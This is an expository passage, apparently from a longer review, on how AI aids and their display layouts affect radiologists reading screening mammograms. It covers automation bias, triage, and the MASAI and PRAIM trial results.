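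Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the error rate was far higher than in systems used clinically and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate is hard to avoid in an experiment, because with the aid in the earlier example a radiologist would have to read about 20,000 screening mammograms to see 12 cancers the aid had missed. Starting with ten correct suggestions may also have made the radiologists more trusting, since they saw none of the early failures that made students check more carefully in the control-room experiment. The result is good evidence that even experienced radiologists can follow wrong advice, but a poor estimate of how often they do in real screening.

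In a later mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice less often. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports rates of 36% when the advice came first and 34% when it came after the radiologist's own reading.

Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests. Experience may offer less protection when an aid fails to flag a cancer. Readers in the British eye-tracking study missed far more of these cancers with the aid than without it, though they had a median of 14 years' experience (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*).

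Dratsch and colleagues' interface included a heatmap that radiologists could switch off, but their experiment did not compare layouts. It also did not test the safeguards Dratsch suggested, which were showing the aid's confidence, teaching users how it reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

### Reading a list in which half the women have cancer

Researchers usually add cancer cases to their test sets, since otherwise they would need thousands of mammograms to collect a few dozen. The added cases may change how radiologists read. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, using 758 old screening mammograms from a Swedish hospital. Half came from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years.

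Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and two radiologists discussed any that either reader had flagged. They worked first without an aid and then, at least six weeks later, with one that showed its marks and a score from the start. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer. The researchers set the aid's cutoff to match an average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. The table compares the results with the decisions the hospital's radiologists had made at the time. The sensitivity index (d′) is calculated from the published counts.

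| Reading | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.43 |
| Study, without aid | 81% | 67% | 1.33 |
| Study, with aid | 75% | 86% | 1.75 |
| Aid alone | 69% | 96% | 2.25 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to recall women. That probably explains part of the difference from the original screening, but a change of cutoff alone would have left d′ about the same. The study radiologists also had no earlier mammograms or medical histories to consult, and their false alarms did not send anyone for a biopsy. The study therefore can't show how much of the change came from prevalence.

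With the aid, the radiologists' results became more like the aid's. They caught 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 they had caught before, and they recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Their d′ improved but stayed below that of the aid alone, as in many of the laboratory experiments.

Across both reader positions, radiologists changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal and only 6 from normal to suspicious. About a third of the 168 women had cancer. Some readings would have changed on a second look anyway, but random changes would not be so one-sided. A low score or the lack of a mark seems to have led the radiologists to dismiss findings that had worried them earlier. The average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

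These rates could not apply to a real screening programme. Among 1,000 women, 6 of them with cancer, the study radiologists would have recalled about 325 healthy women without the aid and 139 with it, compared with 16 at the original rate. An aid that reduces false alarms in such a study may have far fewer to prevent in ordinary screening.

### Sorting mammograms before anyone reads them

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. An aid can reduce this work by sorting mammograms into those that need two readers, one or none. This sorting is part of the layout because it determines what radiologists see, the order they see it in and what they expect to find.

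The earlier arithmetic supports sorting. A radiologist who spent 16 seconds on each unflagged mammogram would read for more than six hours before reaching one with cancer, and might not recognise it. At 30 seconds per flagged mammogram, the radiologist would reach one with cancer about every ten minutes.

Simulations suggest that letting software sort examinations could save radiologists much of their reading work. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. Sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist could have reduced human reading by about 70%, while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch simulation with more than 40,000 examinations, in which the software made the decision only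 when it was confident. Radiologists' work fell by 38%, with no change in recalls or cancers detected.

An aid can be useful for sorting mammograms even if it is less accurate on its own than the radiologists. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), removing the mammograms that such an aid rated least suspicious could improve sensitivity at some false-alarm rates, because some of them belonged to healthy women whom radiologists would have recalled.

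However, such simulations usually combine the aid's output with readings that radiologists made before it existed. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) points out that this assumes radiologists would read the remaining mammograms the same way. If they change their cutoff when cancer is more common among those mammograms, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest, the simulations could be wrong about both recalls and missed cancers.

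How much an aid changes the prevalence among the mammograms a radiologist reads depends on how well it separates cancers from normal cases. Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that removing half of the mammograms from a population with a prevalence of 0.4% would raise it only to 0.8%. But an aid might put 88% of the cancers on a high-risk list containing only a tenth of the mammograms. If screening detected 5 cancers per 1,000 women, about 1 woman in 23 on that list would have one of them, compared with 1 in 1,500 on the other list. Radiologists who knew which list they were reading would have good reason to use different cutoffs, though they might make the cutoffs too different.

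### Scores and marks in the Swedish trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score in the worklist and beside the image, so they knew it before they began reading.

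The marks were available only for scores of 8 to 10, and the trial instructed radiologists to turn them on after their own search. Each mark had its own score for how suspicious that place was. Lång and colleagues explain that the trial limited the marks to about 30% of mammograms to avoid disturbing reading or increasing false alarms. The worklist also labelled the riskiest 1% of mammograms "10H", and radiologists were told to recall women with this label unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

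The layout therefore combined several designs that other experiments have tested separately. The overall score was a graded status display, visible from the start. The marks appeared after the reader's first search, but the reader did not have to record an answer before seeing them. The 10H label was close to a recommendation. Most mammograms had a low score, so the display showed little for routine cases and more for suspicious ones.

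The software helped radiologists detect more cancers with less reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results on interval cancers.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Mammogram readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
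| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Almost all the extra recalls were of women who had cancer, since each group had about 770 false alarms. The interval cancer rate was no worse with AI support, but the trial doesn't show that it was lower (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Later screening would probably have found some of the other extra cancers. Others may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment but still counted towards the higher sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues' results are fairly reassuring about this, because most of the extra cancers were invasive, and low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. But as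 Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

### Labels and alerts in the German programme

The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Its layout showed radiologists less than MASAI's did. The software labelled the least suspicious 57% of mammograms "normal" in the worklist. Radiologists saw no AI output while reading the rest. If a radiologist then called a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could change the reading or reject the alert.

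This is advice on disagreement, but limiting it to the cases where the software was most confident solves much of the problem of frequent false alerts. Radiologists using the software saw an alert on 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, fewer than one in a hundred. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one flag in 19 in the earlier example, even though the PRAIM radiologists had already judged these mammograms to be normal. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers, but a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

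The "normal" label uses automation bias by design. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that radiologists may be less likely to recall a healthy woman if her mammogram has the label. When radiologists overruled it, they were seldom right, with 1,905 recalls leading to 20 cancer diagnoses. But screening would have missed those cancers if nobody had read the labelled mammograms. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the label and 30 seconds on those with no label or alert. Some of that difference must come from the images, since normal mammograms are easier to read.

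With AI support, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Most of the extra cancers were confined to the milk ducts, so unnecessary diagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues planned to study interval cancers later.

The adjustment was necessary because the layout unexpectedly influenced which program radiologists used. For each examination, they chose between the AI software and their usual program, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read all the mammograms labelled normal in the AI software, which could list them together for faster reading, then switched programs for the rest, so more of the difficult mammograms ended up in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this and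 checked the result in several ways, but randomly assigning the mammograms would have been more convincing.

### Separating the layout from the aid

Both studies changed several things at once. In MASAI's AI group, the software sorted mammograms by risk and added scores and marks, and most mammograms had one reader instead of two. PRAIM kept two readers but added labels and alerts. Radiologists without AI had neither the software's findings nor any display of them, so the results can't show whether the display mattered. MASAI's results might have been better or worse if it had kept the sorting but hidden the scores.

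*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, compares three ways of using AI. Detection rose by 29% in MASAI, by 4% in a Swedish trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, and by 14% in a Korean study in which AI supported radiologists reading alone. These figures can't be used to rank the three arrangements because each study compared its arrangement with something different, and the reviewers advise against using their own combined estimate.

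A direct test of layout would compare two displays while keeping the software and sorting the same. MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, and a similar method could decide whether the scores are visible. But the trial would need about 230,000 women per layout, more than four times the number in each MASAI group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the cancer detection rate from 6.4 to 5.8 per 1,000. For a 10% difference in recalls, about 70,000 per layout would be enough. Differences in reading time would be much easier to detect but would not show whether the faster layout was safe.

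### Showing when the aid is uncertain

A likelihood alarm for mammograms could show a separate message for uncertain cases. Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented such a display at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting, which ended on December 3, 2026.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a framework that sorts mammograms into three zones. A mammogram falls in the rule-in zone if the aid's positive prediction is reliable and in the rule-out zone if its negative prediction is reliable. In the uncertain zone, the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement. Unlike a confidence percentage, the display includes guidance on how to use the information.

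Radiologists caught 61.7% of cancers without an aid, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones, although the article's summary gives the last figure as 93%. The negative predictive value, the chance that a woman cleared by the radiologist did not have cancer, rose from 66.4% without an aid to 71.1% with standard AI and 94.6% with the three zones. Specificity and the area under the curve did not differ significantly.

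The gain in sensitivity is large, but these figures do not reflect ordinary screening. A negative predictive value of 66% means that cancer was very common in the test set, probably present in about half of the cases. At a prevalence of 6 per 1,000, a radiologist who caught 62% of cancers and cleared 76% of healthy women would already have a negative predictive value of 99.7%. The three zones could then raise it by at most about 0.3 percentage points, even if they found every cancer. Such a large rise in sensitivity with no loss of specificity should also have clearly raised the area under the curve. The area did not rise significantly, which suggests that the study was small. Bahl herself called for larger reader studies and tests in different screening populations.

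*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, another recent study that treated uncertain cases separately, compared several ways of combining radiologists with an aid. Combining both decisions in uncertain cases raised sensitivity from 54.8% for radiologists alone to 83.9%, and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. Recalling a woman whenever either the radiologist or the aid suspects cancer can only add false alarms, so the higher specificity must come from the aid's influence on other readings. The result therefore doesn't show how much treating uncertain cases separately contributed.

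PRAIM's layout already divided mammograms in a similar way, into those labelled "normal", those with no label and a few that could trigger an alert. The main difference is that PRAIM's radiologists had to read a suspicious mammogram before they learned that the software had flagged it. A useful next experiment would compare showing the three zones before the first reading with showing them after it. It would also have to count cancers in the rule-out zone separately, because radiologists are told that the aid is reliable there and so have the least reason to look for its mistakes.
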